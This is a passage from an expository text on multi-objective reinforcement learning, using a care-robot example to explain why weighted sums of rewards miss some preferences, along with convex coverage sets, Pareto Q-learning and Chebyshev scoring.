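Roijers and colleagues see no reason to rule out stochastic policies in most applications, but note that they can be undesirable or even unethical. Grand-Clément gives the example of medical treatment, where a rule that randomises between treatments for patients in the same condition is difficult to justify to doctors. If the widower's family rules out using a coin toss to decide how much help he gets, C is Pareto-optimal again, and no weights select it.

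The robot may be able to avoid this by changing its routine from day to day. If it alternates between A and B, starting with A, it earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + ... = 5.26 on safety and 4.74 on independence. This deterministic policy beats C on both aims, but it is not stationary, because it depends on the day as well as on the widower's situation.

*Reinforcement learning of pareto-optimal multiobjective policies using steering* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2015) develops this idea into learning algorithms that combine several deterministic policies over time. *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2017) reports that two such algorithms substantially outperformed stationary deterministic policies. A ban on randomising therefore matters most when the agent must also commit to one course of action, as the robot had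 to on the first morning.

Randomising may not be enough if the agent can use only some of the possible policies. Suppose the robot visits the widower twice a day but cannot tell the visits apart or remember what it did, so it must help with the same probability p on each visit. If he is safe only when it helps both times, and independent only when it holds back both times, the expected daily rewards for safety and independence are p² and (1 − p)². Setting p = 0.5 gives (0.25, 0.25), while p = 1 gives (1, 0) and p = 0 gives (0, 1). The front bends inwards, so maximising a weighted sum selects only the two extremes. If the robot could toss a coin once and remember the result all day, the expected rewards would be (0.5, 0.5).

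Experts may also disagree about what the actions do. The proof assumes the same transition probabilities for every expert, so that a single set of visit frequencies determines all the returns. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, action 1 earns 1 if the first expert is right, and action 2 earns 4 if the second is right. The wrong action earns nothing and delays the result by a step, with a discount factor of 0.5. An agent that takes action 1 and then action 2 earns 1 if the first expert is right and 2 if the second is. A stationary policy can't change its action probabilities after action 1 has been tried, so if it earns 2 under the second expert's model, it earns only 0.8 under the first's.

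Policies with memory still give a convex set in this setting, so every Pareto-optimal policy is still optimal for some choice of weights. But Grand-Clément notes that finding the best policy for given weights is NP-hard, even for two models with equal weights, so no known method solves every case efficiently. An engineer can no longer add the experts' rewards and optimise the sum with a standard algorithm.

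The guarantee also applies to a fixed starting state, or to fixed probabilities over starting states. Lu and colleagues consider a stricter test, under which a policy counts as an improvement only if it lowers no return from any starting state. In their two-state example, no other stationary policy improves on tossing a fair coin in both states by this test. But no weights on the two reward functions select the coin-tossing policy, because another policy earns more on both when the process starts in X. Someone who insists that nobody should lose, wherever the process starts, may therefore want policies that weighted sums still can't select.

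### Averages and single outcomes

A value vector contains averages, but if the robot tosses its coin once, the widower will be either entirely safe with no independence or entirely independent with no safety. Whether the value vector (5, 5) describes this fairly depends on how an expert applies her utility function.

There are two ways to apply a utility function u when the list of returns R depends on chance. The first method averages each return and then applies u to the averages, which gives u(E[R]), where E is the average over chance. This is the utility of expected returns, called scalarised expected return (SER) in the literature. The second method applies u to each possible outcome and then averages the scores, which gives E[u(R)]. This is the expected utility of returns, or expected scalarised return (ESR).

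Under a weighted sum, the average score of a randomised policy always equals the score of its average returns. For example, at weights of 0.7 and 0.3, policy A scores 7 and policy B scores 3. A policy that chooses between them by a fair coin flip has an average score of 5, and the weighted sum of its average returns is also 5. These two values can differ for an expert who scores a policy by the worse of its two returns.

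| Policy | Value vector | Utility of expected returns | Expected utility of returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C, which stands by and helps | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| A coin tossed once, on the first morning | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| A coin tossed every morning | (5, 5) | 5 | about 4.1 |
| A and B on alternate days | (5.26, 4.74) | 4.74 | 4.74 |

The single coin toss is better than C by the first method but worthless by the second, because one return is zero whichever way the coin lands. Tossing the coin every morning does much better, since good and bad days tend to balance out, although the two returns in any one life will still differ somewhat.

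The two coin policies have the same value vector, so every weighted sum gives them the same score. An expert who prefers one to the other cannot express that preference through weights on safety and independence, even if the robot may use any randomised policy.

The appropriate method depends on what the expert is judging. A company with robots in thousands of homes might reasonably look at average returns across all of them. The widower's daughter has only one father, so she has more reason to score each outcome separately. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives autonomous driving as a case where people care about the distribution of returns as well as the average. It extends Pareto-optimality to compare whole distributions, and its method finds policies to suit different preferences about uncertainty.

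If the expert does judge policies by their average results, randomising is enough to optimise many utility functions besides weighted sums. Luo and Pappas prove that, for any utility function that always improves when one average cost falls and the others stay the same, the best policy can be a mixture of deterministic Pareto-optimal policies. The mixture needs no more of these policies than there are cost functions. Their proof assumes that the designer knows how the environment works. Ding and colleagues find that a common family of learning methods can have trouble finding the policy whose expected returns have the highest utility when the environment itself involves chance.

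## Preferences that are not weighted sums

If the robot is allowed to randomize, an expert who judges policies by their averages can often get the policy she wants, even when her utility function isn't a weighted sum. But a weighted sum that describes her preferences must also put her second and third choices in the right order.

### Four kinds of preference

Skalse and Abate define four preferences that people could plausibly hold and that are not weighted sums. All four rank policies by their value vectors.

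Someone with a strict priority among aims compares two policies on the most important aim and considers the next aim only if the policies tie. A hospital does this if it treats patients in order of urgency and uses time of arrival only to separate equally urgent cases. Such a preference is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter.

A worst-case preference, also called max-min, ranks a policy by its lowest return. Parents of two children have this preference if they judge a holiday by how much the less happy child enjoyed it.

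A third kind of preference is to meet as many thresholds as possible. A student who wants to pass as many exams as she can gains nothing from scoring 95 when 50 is enough to pass.

The fourth is to maximise one aim subject to a minimum on another, like a household that saves a certain amount each month and spends the rest on whatever it enjoys most. Any policy that meets the minimum ranks above any policy that misses it, and policies that miss it rank by how close they come.

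An expert with each of these preferences would rank the care robot's three routines as follows.

| Preference | Ranking of A (10, 0), B (0, 10) and C (4, 4) |
| --- | --- |
| Strict priority for safety | A, C, B |
| Worst case | C, then A and B tied |
| Most thresholds met, with a threshold of 4 on each aim | C, then A and B tied |
| Most independence, with a floor of 3 on safety | C, A, B |

Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 reproduce the first ranking. No non-negative weights reproduce the other three, because C comes first in each and is unsupported.

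### Why a new reward function does not help

Skalse and Abate prove that a designer cannot represent any additional expert preferences by replacing the safety and independence rewards with a new reward function written from scratch. If some reward function on states and actions ranks all policies, including stochastic ones, exactly as the expert does, then some weighted sum of the original reward functions gives the same ranking. The weights may be negative, since the theorem does not require the expert to want more of every reward.

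The proof relies on expected returns being linear in the visit frequencies. Let R be the new reward function. The expert's ranking depends only on value vectors, so two policies with the same value vector tie, and they must have the same score under R. So if a change in the frequencies leaves all the original returns unchanged, the score under R does not change either.

So far this covers only changes from one policy's frequencies to another's. But if a policy takes every action with positive probability, any small enough change to its frequencies that keeps the balance equations satisfied gives the frequencies of another policy. Because all the functions are linear, the result extends to changes of any size. A linear function that changes only when at least one of several other linear functions changes must be a weighted sum of them plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.

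Suppose the robot can choose again each morning, and a reward function gives it 1 point for each day it stands by and nothing for anything else. Its score always equals 50 − 5 × safety − 5 × independence, so this reward function is a weighted sum of the other two, with weights of −5 and −5, plus a constant. C gets 50 − 20 − 20 = 10, while A, B and the fair coin all get 0. C comes first only because a lower total of safety and independence gives a higher score. The reward function also ranks the coin, worth (5, 5), below C, which an expert with a worst-case preference would not do.

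### The four preferences and their exceptions

Skalse and Abate use the theorem to show that no reward function on states and actions can express any of the four preferences, except in degenerate cases. The robot's policies alone illustrate why.

Under a worst-case preference, A and B both score 0, and a fair coin flip between them scores 5. Under any weighted sum, the coin flip's score is the average of the scores of A and B, so if A and B tie, the coin flip ties with them.

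The threshold preference sorts policies into only a few ranks. With two thresholds, a policy can meet none, one or both. A weighted sum that gives two policies different scores also gives infinitely many different scores to their mixtures.

A weighted sum with fixed weights cannot represent a preference for independence subject to a minimum level of safety. Above the minimum, only independence matters, so the weight on safety would have to be zero, but below it only safety matters, so the weight on independence would have to be zero.

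A weighted sum cannot represent a strict priority for safety that uses independence only to break ties. The sum must give independence some weight to break ties, but with any such weight, a large enough loss of independence outweighs a small enough gain in safety.

| Preference | When a weighted sum can express it |
| --- | --- |
| Strict priority | Any two reward functions that distinguish between policies rank them identically or in exactly opposite orders |
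| Worst case | One return is never higher than any of the others, whatever the policy |
| Most thresholds met | No choice of policy affects whether any threshold is met |
| Floor on one aim | Every policy meets the floor, no policy does, or both reward functions rank policies identically |

The worst-case preference has another exception, which Skalse and Abate don't list. If all the reward functions rank the policies identically, the lowest return ranks them the same way. In all these cases the expert has no real trade-off to make, because a single reward function determines her ranking or she is indifferent between all the policies.

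### Ranking is harder than choosing

The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. Weights are much more useful to a designer who needs only the best one. Any weight above 0.5 on safety selects A, the first choice of an expert who gives safety strict priority. With randomisation, each of the four preferences has a best policy on the Pareto front. Randomisation also makes the front convex, so some weights give that policy the highest score, though other policies may tie with it.

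Such ties can matter a lot. Suppose the floor on safety is 3 and the robot may choose randomly between A and B. The best policy is then to choose A with 30% probability and B otherwise, which is worth (3, 7). At equal weights, this policy gets the highest possible weighted sum, but so does always choosing B. If training ended at B, the designer would see a perfect score even though the robot had no safety at all.

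Even a designer who can choose any reward function cannot always make the wanted policies optimal and all others worse. Skalse and Abate show that no reward function can do this for the instruction "always go in the same direction". If always going left and always going right are both optimal, then so is going left in some places and right in others. It is also impossible to make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. Abel and colleagues provide efficient algorithms that, at least in small and fully known environments, decide whether a suitable reward function exists and construct one if it does.

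### Weights that give the worst-case value

The worst-case preference has an exact mathematical link to weighted sums. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, if policies may randomise,

max over policies of min(V1, ..., Vk) = min over weights of [max over policies of (w1·V1 + ... + wk·Vk)],

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. On the left is the best worst-case value that any policy can achieve. To compute the right-hand side, a designer would find the highest weighted score for each choice of weights and then take the lowest of these scores.

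The right-hand side cannot be smaller, because a weighted average is never below the smallest value in it. For any weights, then, the policy with the best worst case has a weighted score at least as high as its lowest return. Equality requires the set of achievable value vectors to be convex, and Park and colleagues derive the equality from the duality theorem of linear programming.

When safety has weight w, the robot's highest weighted score is the larger of 10w and 10(1 − w). This score falls from 10 at either extreme to 5 at equal weights. The best worst-case value is also 5, which the robot achieves by tossing a fair coin. If the robot may not toss coins, its best worst-case value is 4, from C, while the right-hand side remains 5, so the equation fails.

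Park and colleagues also prove that the highest weighted score is a convex function of the weights. An algorithm that adjusts the weights step by step to lower this score therefore cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is higher than the global one. They use this result to develop a practical learning method.

However, the right weights give the right value but not necessarily the right policy. At equal weights, A scores 5, the same as the coin, but A's worst case is 0. Park and colleagues demonstrate the problem with almost the same example, in which three actions earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. They solve it by adding an entropy bonus, like the one in CAPQL. With a bonus of strength α, the agent takes each of the first two actions with probability 1/(2 + e^(−1/(2α))), which approaches one half as α shrinks. At α = 0.1, it takes the third action only about 0.3% of the time.

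The weights also change with the environment, even when the expert's preference stays the same. Suppose better sensors double the safety of A, so that it scores (20, 0). The robot then gets the best worst case, about 6.67, by choosing A one third of the time. The weight on safety that gives this value drops from 1/2 to 1/3. If the designer kept equal weights, A would score 10 and B would score 5, so the robot would do everything for the widower and leave him no independence. The expert's weights depend on both her preference and the robot's options, so nobody can work them out just by asking her.

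### Very large weights

Strict priority seems the easiest of the four to imitate, because a designer can give the first aim a very large weight. In some cases this works perfectly.

A designer wants a rescue robot to save as many people as possible and, among plans that save equally many, to take the least time. Each mission lasts at most 75 time steps, and the designer subtracts one point per step, without discounting. A weight of 76 points per person saved reproduces this priority exactly, because saving one more person adds 76 points and the largest possible difference in time is worth only 75. A weight of 75 would not be enough, because saving one person in 75 steps would tie with saving nobody in zero steps.

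This works because the number of people saved is a whole number, so two outcomes that differ on the first aim differ by at least 1. Expected values can differ by much less. Suppose a careful plan takes 75 steps and is certain to save one person, while a quick plan takes 10 steps and saves that person with 99% probability. Strict priority favours the careful plan, but with a weight of 76 on the first aim, the careful plan scores 1 and the quick plan scores 65.24.

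A weight above 6,500 would correct this case, but if the quick plan succeeded 99.99% of the time, the weight would have to exceed 650,000. When the robot may randomise with any probabilities, the gap in success probability between two policies can be arbitrarily small, so no finite weight is enough. With a finite list of deterministic policies, there is a smallest nonzero gap, so a large enough weight exists, but the designer has to know the gap to choose it. Skalse and Abate also note that approximating strict priority with weights requires knowing in advance how large the returns can be. They leave open how much an agent could lose, in general, by following a single reward function that only approximates the real preference.

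A large weight may describe many people's preferences more accurately than the strict priority it approximates. These people would put lives before time when the outcomes are certain, but would not spend another 65 steps to raise the chance of a rescue from 99.99% to 100%.

### Adding the missing consideration to the list

A defender of weighted sums can reply that the designer's list of rewards was too short. If an expert cares about the smaller of the two returns, the designer can add that as a third reward function and give it all the weight. C then scores 4, while A and B score 0.

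A return is a total over the widower's whole time with the robot, but the robot receives its rewards day by day. The designer can get around this by rewarding the robot each day for any increase in the smaller total. If we ignore discounting and the robot has provided four safe days and three independent ones after a week, the smaller total is 3. Another independent day raises it to 4 and earns a reward of 1, while another safe day earns 0. If the week had instead had three safe days and four independent ones, another safe day would earn 1 and another independent day 0. The same routine in the same house can earn 1 or 0 depending on the past, so this is no longer a reward function on states and actions.

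*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes the same construction for any utility function over histories. The reward for a step is how much that step changes the utility of the history so far. The paper points out that the agent may need to remember its whole history to calculate this reward, but the care robot only has to remember how far one total is ahead of the other. Once this number is part of the state, the problem is an ordinary one again, with more states.

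Memory also fixes the instruction about going in one direction, since an agent that remembers its first move can be rewarded for repeating it. But memory helps only if the expert applies her utility function to each outcome. If she applies it to averages, the robot can't work out the average from what it remembers about one widower. In an undergraduate honours thesis, *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, Ding (2022) gave a learning agent statistics about its performance across many runs. On a small test problem involving chance, this agent found the policy whose expected returns had the highest utility more often than a standard method did, but not every time.

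Some preferences are hard to include in a weighted sum because they concern what could happen, whether or not it does. A daughter may want her widowed father always to be able to reach a telephone, even if he never makes a call. Skalse and Abate call such requirements modal. They prove that an ordinary reward function can express a modal requirement in any one environment, but that no single reward function can express it in all environments unless the requirement is vacuous. A designer could write a reward function for the father's house by listing every spot from which he can reach the phone, but would need a new list if someone moved the furniture.

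If the designer may add anything to the list, she can add the expert's entire utility function and give it a weight of 1. A weighted sum then represents the expert trivially, without giving any information about the expert's preferences. For a population, a shared list is useful only if it has far fewer items than there are experts, and it won't if each expert needs an extra item of her own.

### The dispute over a single reward

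The same issues underlie a dispute about whether maximising one reward can account for intelligence in general. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that it can. They think multiple aims are not an obstacle because a scalar reward (a single number at each step) can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that a weighted combination of rewards is a scalar reward, but object that it limits the trade-offs an agent can find. They add that no scalar value can represent some utilities, such as strict priorities. They also argue that scalar reward is a special case rather than the general one, because a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry. An agent that learns about each aim separately can also adapt quickly when the desired trade-off changes.

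Vamplew and colleagues argue partly from biology. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and the brain appears to value food more highly when an animal is hungry. They conclude that the relative value of the drives varies with context, which limits any account based on a single objective. This is a good argument against fixed weights, but a weaker one against scalar reward. If hunger is part of the state, a single reward function can give more reward for food when the animal is hungry.

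Skalse and Abate's results on risk go against Silver and colleagues. Someone might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists model this with a utility function that rises less steeply as the return grows. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, the returns of two reward functions that rank all possible sequences of states and actions the same way can differ only in scale and by a constant. A reward function on states and actions therefore cannot reproduce such a curved utility of the original return for every sequence, but one that depends on history can.

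Richard Sutton, an author of *Reward is enough*, had earlier proposed a broader claim, the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Bowling and colleagues set out to settle this hypothesis. They identify five conditions that a preference over uncertain histories must satisfy for it to hold, but they neither confirm nor reject the hypothesis itself.

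1. Completeness: the person can compare any two prospects, even if only to find them equally good.
2. Transitivity: if she prefers the first prospect to the second and the second to the third, she prefers the first to the third.
3. Independence: if she prefers one prospect to another, she still does after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect.
4. Continuity: if one prospect ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it is.
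5. Temporal indifference: putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility function over whole histories such that the prospect with the higher average utility is always preferred. The fifth allows that utility to be built from rewards that depend only on the latest step. The factor in this axiom is the discount, which may vary from step to step.

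When an expert applies the four preferences to averages, each of them breaks one of the classical axioms.

| Preference | An axiom it breaks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict priority for safety | Continuity | A coin worth (4, 6) ranks between A and C, but any mixture of A and C with some chance of A beats it |
| Worst case | Independence | A and B tie, but an equal mixture of A and B beats B |
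| Most thresholds met, at 4 each | Independence | A and B tie, but an equal mixture of A and B beats B |
| Floor of 3 on safety | Independence | A beats B, but an equal mixture of A and B beats A |

Bowling and colleagues give their own example for a floor, and show that a floor can break continuity too.

Whether this counts against the preferences or against the axioms depends mostly on how convincing the independence axiom is. Bowling and colleagues argue that someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate, because the chance of chocolate doesn't affect which fruit is better. But when average safety must stay above a floor, the other half of the mixture does matter. A company might find B unacceptable as its only routine but acceptable in half of its homes if the other half use A. Bowling and colleagues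 don't consider such a rule a goal in their sense, whereas Vamplew and colleagues would take it as a reason to keep the rewards separate. The theorem establishes which preferences a scalar reward can express, but it doesn't determine which preferences experts have or should have.

The objection from independence disappears if the expert applies her worst-case rule to each widower's life and then averages the results. She is then maximising the average of a utility, so her preferences satisfy the first four axioms. They violate only the fifth, and they satisfy that too once the state includes memory.

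Completeness may be harder to defend with real experts. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on whether values such as justice and mercy can be compared. An expert who declines to rank safety against independence isn't indifferent between them, and any single score would imply a comparison she refused to make.

### A classical test for a sum

Decision analysts worked on a version of this problem long before reinforcement learning researchers did. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) gives a condition called additive independence. It holds if a person's preferences between gambles depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes for each aim taken separately, not on how outcomes for different aims are combined. If she maximises expected utility, her utility is a sum of one function for each aim exactly when this condition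 holds.

A designer can test whether an expert's preferences are additive by asking the expert to compare two gambles, each decided by a fair coin. The first gives the widower returns of either (10, 10) or (0, 0) on his two aims, and the second gives him either (10, 0) or (0, 10). Both offer an even chance of 10 or 0 on each aim, so an expert with additive preferences must be indifferent between them. An expert who scores each life by its worse return values the first gamble at 5 and the second at 0. Another expert might prefer the second because it never leaves the widower with nothing.

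If she is indifferent here and in all similar comparisons, her utility is a sum of functions, one for each aim, but those functions might still be curved. Her utility is a weighted sum of the returns themselves only if she is also risk-neutral on each aim, so that she values 5 points of safety for certain the same as an even chance of 10 or 0. If she prefers the certain 5, no weights on safety and independence can represent that preference.

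## What the convex coverage set covers and what it leaves out

A designer who doesn't know the experts' weights can train several policies in advance and let each expert pick one later. If a weighted sum of the reward functions represents every expert's preferences, she only needs to prepare a convex coverage set, which may contain a handful of policies even when the robot could follow thousands. Experts with other preferences may not find what they want in the set, depending on whether the robot may randomise and whether they judge averages or single outcomes.

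### Three sets that are easy to confuse

Roijers and colleagues define the convex hull as every policy that is best for at least one choice of weights. A convex coverage set (CCS) is any part of the convex hull that still contains a best policy for every choice of weights. A Pareto coverage set is a part of the Pareto front that contains, for every available policy, one that matches or beats it on every reward function. (In geometry, "convex hull" means the smallest convex shape around some points, which for A, B and C would be the whole triangle.)

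| Smallest version of each set | The robot picks one routine for certain | The robot may toss a coin on the first morning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convex hull | A, B | A, B and every coin between them |
| Convex coverage set | A, B | A, B |
| Pareto coverage set | A, B, C | A, B and every coin between them |

A CCS can omit a policy that is best for some weights if it includes another policy that ties with it at those weights. If C were worth (5, 5), it would tie with A and B at equal weights and belong to the convex hull, but A and B alone would still form a CCS. Leaving out C would not make an expert with equal weights worse off, as judged by those weights.

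The convex coverage set also depends on the starting conditions. The policies that suit a widower who starts out healthy may not suit one who has just broken a hip, so a designer who gets these conditions wrong may prepare the wrong set of policies.

### Preparing first and choosing later

Roijers and colleagues give the example of a transport system that has to balance travel time against pollution. Economists can put a price on both, but the operator pays for pollution with credits whose price changes constantly, and working out a new plan every day may take too long. The operator can instead compute a convex coverage set once, then each day weight its value vectors by the current prices and run the policy with the highest total.

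The weights may also be unknown because nobody can state them. Committee members may struggle to say how many points of independence a point of safety is worth, but find it easy to choose between two routines whose effects they can see. Decision analysts therefore usually present the alternatives before asking for preferences.

Hayes and colleagues say that engineers tend instead to guess a reward function, train the agent, look at its behaviour and adjust the rewards until the behaviour is acceptable. The result may be far from the best available, and the engineers have made a trade-off that wasn't theirs to make. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that must engage both quickly and smoothly. The researchers in the earlier study used a single reward and got acceptable results, while those in the later one tried several utility functions and found better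 policies.

A method called MORAL learns experts' weights by asking them questions, but it too can only aim for policies that some weights select.

### Optimistic Linear Support

There are infinitely many weights, and Roijers and colleagues remark that it isn't obvious how to cover them all by solving ordinary problems one at a time. Optimistic Linear Support, an algorithm by Roijers, Shimon Whiteson and Frans Oliehoek, does so in a finite number of runs. With two reward functions and a weight of w on the first, it works as follows.

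1. Solve the problem with all the weight on one reward function, and then with all the weight on the other. Keep both value vectors.
2. Plot the score of each known policy against w. Each plot is a straight line. Find the corner weights, where the highest line changes from one policy to another.
3. At each corner weight, work out how much a new policy could improve the score. The best possible score is a convex function of w, so between two weights at which the designer already knows it, it cannot rise above the straight line joining the two known values. Choose the corner weight with the largest possible improvement.
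4. Solve the ordinary problem at that weight. If the solution scores higher than every known policy, add it to the set and find the new corner weights. Otherwise, cross that corner weight off.
5. Stop when no corner weights are left.

For the robot with routines A, B and C, the first step finds A, worth (10, 0), and B, worth (0, 10). Their scores, 10w and 10(1 − w), cross at w = 0.5, where both are 5. The best possible score is 10 at w = 0 and at w = 1, so a new policy could still score up to 10 at w = 0.5. The algorithm solves the problem at that weight and finds nothing above 5, since C scores only 4. It stops after three runs and returns A and B.

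Suppose the robot has another routine, D, in which it closely watches the stairs and the stove and leaves everything else to the widower. D is worth (6, 6).

| Weight on safety | Best known score | Upper limit | Best policy found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none yet | none yet | A, which scores 10 |
| 0 | 0 | none yet | B, which scores 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | D, which scores 6 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 6.8 | nothing above 6 |
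| 0.6 | 6 | 6.8 | nothing above 6 |

The algorithm finds D on its third run. D scores 6 at every weight, so its line crosses B's at 0.4 and A's at 0.6. The last two runs show that no policy does better at these crossings, so the set is A, B and D. A designer willing to accept a shortfall of 0.8 could have skipped those two runs.

The search can safely stop once every corner weight has passed the test. Between two neighbouring corners, a single policy has the best known score throughout, so that score follows a straight line. The best possible score cannot be below this line, and because it is convex and meets the line at both ends, it cannot be above it either. The best known and best possible scores are therefore equal at every weight in between.

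If the finished set has k policies and there are no ties, it takes k runs to find the policies and k − 1 more to confirm the corners. With more reward functions, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and the number of corners can grow quickly. The guarantee also assumes that each run finds the best policy. If every run comes within some margin of the best score, the finished set does too, but that margin is rarely known for neural-network training.

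The weights can also be read as probabilities, an interpretation that Roijers and colleagues trace to work by White and Kim in 1980. If only one of the reward functions counts and the agent doesn't know which, the probability it assigns to each function serves as that function's weight. Some methods for planning under uncertainty can therefore also compute a CCS.

### When the set is enough

If an expert's preferences are a weighted sum of reward functions, at least one of her best policies is deterministic and depends only on the current state. A convex coverage set (CCS) of such policies is therefore also a CCS for all policies, so it is enough for her even if the robot can use other kinds of policies.

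A convex coverage set (CCS) can be enough for other experts as well, if they judge policies by average returns and the robot may mix policies at random. The value vectors then form a convex set, and Roijers and colleagues prove that mixtures of the policies in a CCS cover the entire Pareto front. So for any utility function that never falls when an average return rises, some mixture is best. Suppose an expert wants average safety of at least 8 and as much independence as possible after that. With A, B and D in the set, the robot can toss a fair coin to choose between A and D, which gives average returns of (8, 3).

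The designer has to mix neighbouring policies, because tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B gives (5, 5) on average, which is worse than D on both aims. Choosing also takes more work for this expert, who has to search through the mixtures, than for someone with weights, who only has to compare three scores.

Roijers and colleagues conclude that a Pareto coverage set is necessary only when the designer must offer several policies, the policies must be deterministic, and the experts' preferences might not be weighted sums. They assume that experts apply their utility functions to average returns. They observe that Pareto optimality is nonetheless the most common goal in research on multiple objectives.

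### What an expert can lose

Suppose the robot has only policies A, B and C, and still has to commit to one on the first morning. An expert scores each policy by the worse of its two returns. The designer has prepared A and B, and will choose between them by coin toss if the expert accepts that.

| What the expert scores | Coin allowed? | Best score from the prepared set | Best score available | Loss |
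| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average returns | yes | 5, from a fair coin | 5 | 0 |
| Average returns | no | 0 | 4, from C | 4 |
| The returns in each actual life | yes | 0 | 4, from C | 4 |

Mixing A and B doesn't help an expert who judges how each life actually turns out, because one aim always ends up at zero. If she has to choose from the convex coverage set, she loses all the value she could have had, even though the set is complete by its own definition.

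If C were worth (4.9, 4.9), no weights would select it, and her loss would rise slightly to 4.9. But if the robot could change its routine from day to day, alternating between A and B would give her 4.74, which is more than C's original value. Relying on the set is therefore most dangerous when the choice is hard to reverse.

A Pareto coverage set doesn't always solve this problem. If coins are allowed, the fair coin beats C on both averages, so a set built from average returns leaves C out too. The designer needs to know what the experts are judging before deciding which policies to discard.

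### Pareto Q-learning

If coins are not allowed, the designer can recover C by keeping the whole Pareto front. Kristof Van Moffaert and Ann Nowé's Pareto Q-learning does this by changing what the agent stores.

Ordinary Q-learning uses the Bellman recursion, in which the best total from a state is the maximum over actions of the immediate reward plus the discounted best total from the next state. It therefore needs only one number for each state-action pair. Pareto Q-learning instead stores a set of value vectors for each pair. To update a set, the agent takes all the vectors available from the next state, removes any that another vector Pareto-dominates, discounts the rest and adds the immediate reward to each.

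Suppose the robot works for two days, chooses a routine each morning, and earns (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.4, 0.4) per day, with no discounting. On the second day, no option beats another, so the robot keeps all three vectors. Adding them to the first day's rewards gives six different totals: (2, 0), (1.4, 0.4), (1, 1), (0.8, 0.8), (0.4, 1.4) and (0, 2). The robot drops (0.8, 0.8) because (1, 1) beats it. If an expert picks (1.4, 0.4), the robot can do everything for the widower on the first day and earn the remaining (0.4, 0.4) by standing by on the second.

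Keeping the convex coverage set takes extra memory and computation. Three options became five in two days, and with many steps and unequal rewards the number of vectors can grow exponentially. Randomness adds to the problem, because if an action can lead to either of two states with ten vectors each, there are up to 100 ways to combine what the agent might do afterwards.

Roijers and colleagues mention two ways to shrink the set. One is to drop a policy if another comes within a small margin of it on every reward function. The other is to assume that experts care about fairness between the aims, so they prefer a more equal split of the same total. Under that assumption, (5, 5) would beat both A and B, but C totals only 8, so the assumption doesn't determine whether an expert should prefer C to A or B.

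### Chebyshev scoring

A designer who needs only one policy at a time can change the scoring rule instead. Chebyshev scoring starts from an ideal point p, which is at least as high as any achievable return on each aim. In the version that Roijers and colleagues use, the score of a value vector V with two entries is

−max[w1(p1 − V1), w2(p2 − V2)] − ε[w1(p1 − V1) + w2(p2 − V2)],

where ε is a small positive number. The first term penalises the largest weighted shortfall. The second makes sure that an improvement on either aim always raises the score, even if the largest shortfall stays the same.

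With the ideal point at (10, 10), equal weights of 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the robot's routines score as follows.

| Policy | Weighted shortfalls | Largest | Sum | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (10, 0) | 0 and 5 | 5 | 5 | −5.05 |
| B (0, 10) | 5 and 0 | 5 | 5 | −5.05 |
| C (4, 4) | 3 and 3 | 3 | 6 | −3.06 |

Policy C is best here. If we ignore the small second term, C is best whenever the weight on safety is between 0.375 and 0.625, A is best above that range, and B is best below it. Every policy on the front is therefore best for some weights.

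These weights are harder to interpret than exchange rates because their effect depends on the ideal point. If the designer wrongly believed that an independence score of 20 was possible and set the ideal point at (10, 20), equal weights would select B, because its largest weighted shortfall would be 5, compared with 8 for C and 10 for A.

Chebyshev scoring also breaks the Bellman recursion, which requires the score of a whole history to equal the sum of its steps' scores. Roijers and colleagues show the failure with two steps that earn (0, 3) and (3, 0), an ideal point of (3, 3), equal weights and no discounting. The total is (3, 3), which gets the maximum score of 0. Scored separately, each step gets −1.515, for a sum of −3.03. An agent that learned from the separate scores would treat both steps as bad, even though the expert considers their total ideal.

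For the same reason, the best action can depend on the rewards the agent has already collected, as with the worst-case preference, so the state must include the running total of each reward.

A designer with a full model of the environment can avoid the recursion and find the best Chebyshev score by linear programming, but this method may return a randomised policy. For the robot it would return the fair coin, which a family that has ruled out coins could not use.

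### One network for every choice of weights

Training and storing a separate policy for each trade-off takes more and more compute and memory as the number of aims grows. Many researchers now train a single neural network, called a preference-conditioned policy, that takes the weights on the aims as an extra input. An expert can then change these weights and see the behaviour change without retraining. The trade-offs the policy can cover depend on the scoring rule used in training.

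Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, present a method of this kind called D³PO, which uses a weighted sum. They say that it cannot go beyond the CCS on concave fronts, and they attribute its gains to better training. D³PO builds on a standard training method that clips each update, which limits how far it can move the policy. It clips the update for each reward function separately and then applies the weights. Ambadkar and colleagues report that applying the weights first cancels up to about 65% of the learning signal, because gains on one reward function offset losses on another. However, some cancelling is expected with a weighted sum, and according to their analysis the order matters only when the clipping takes effect.

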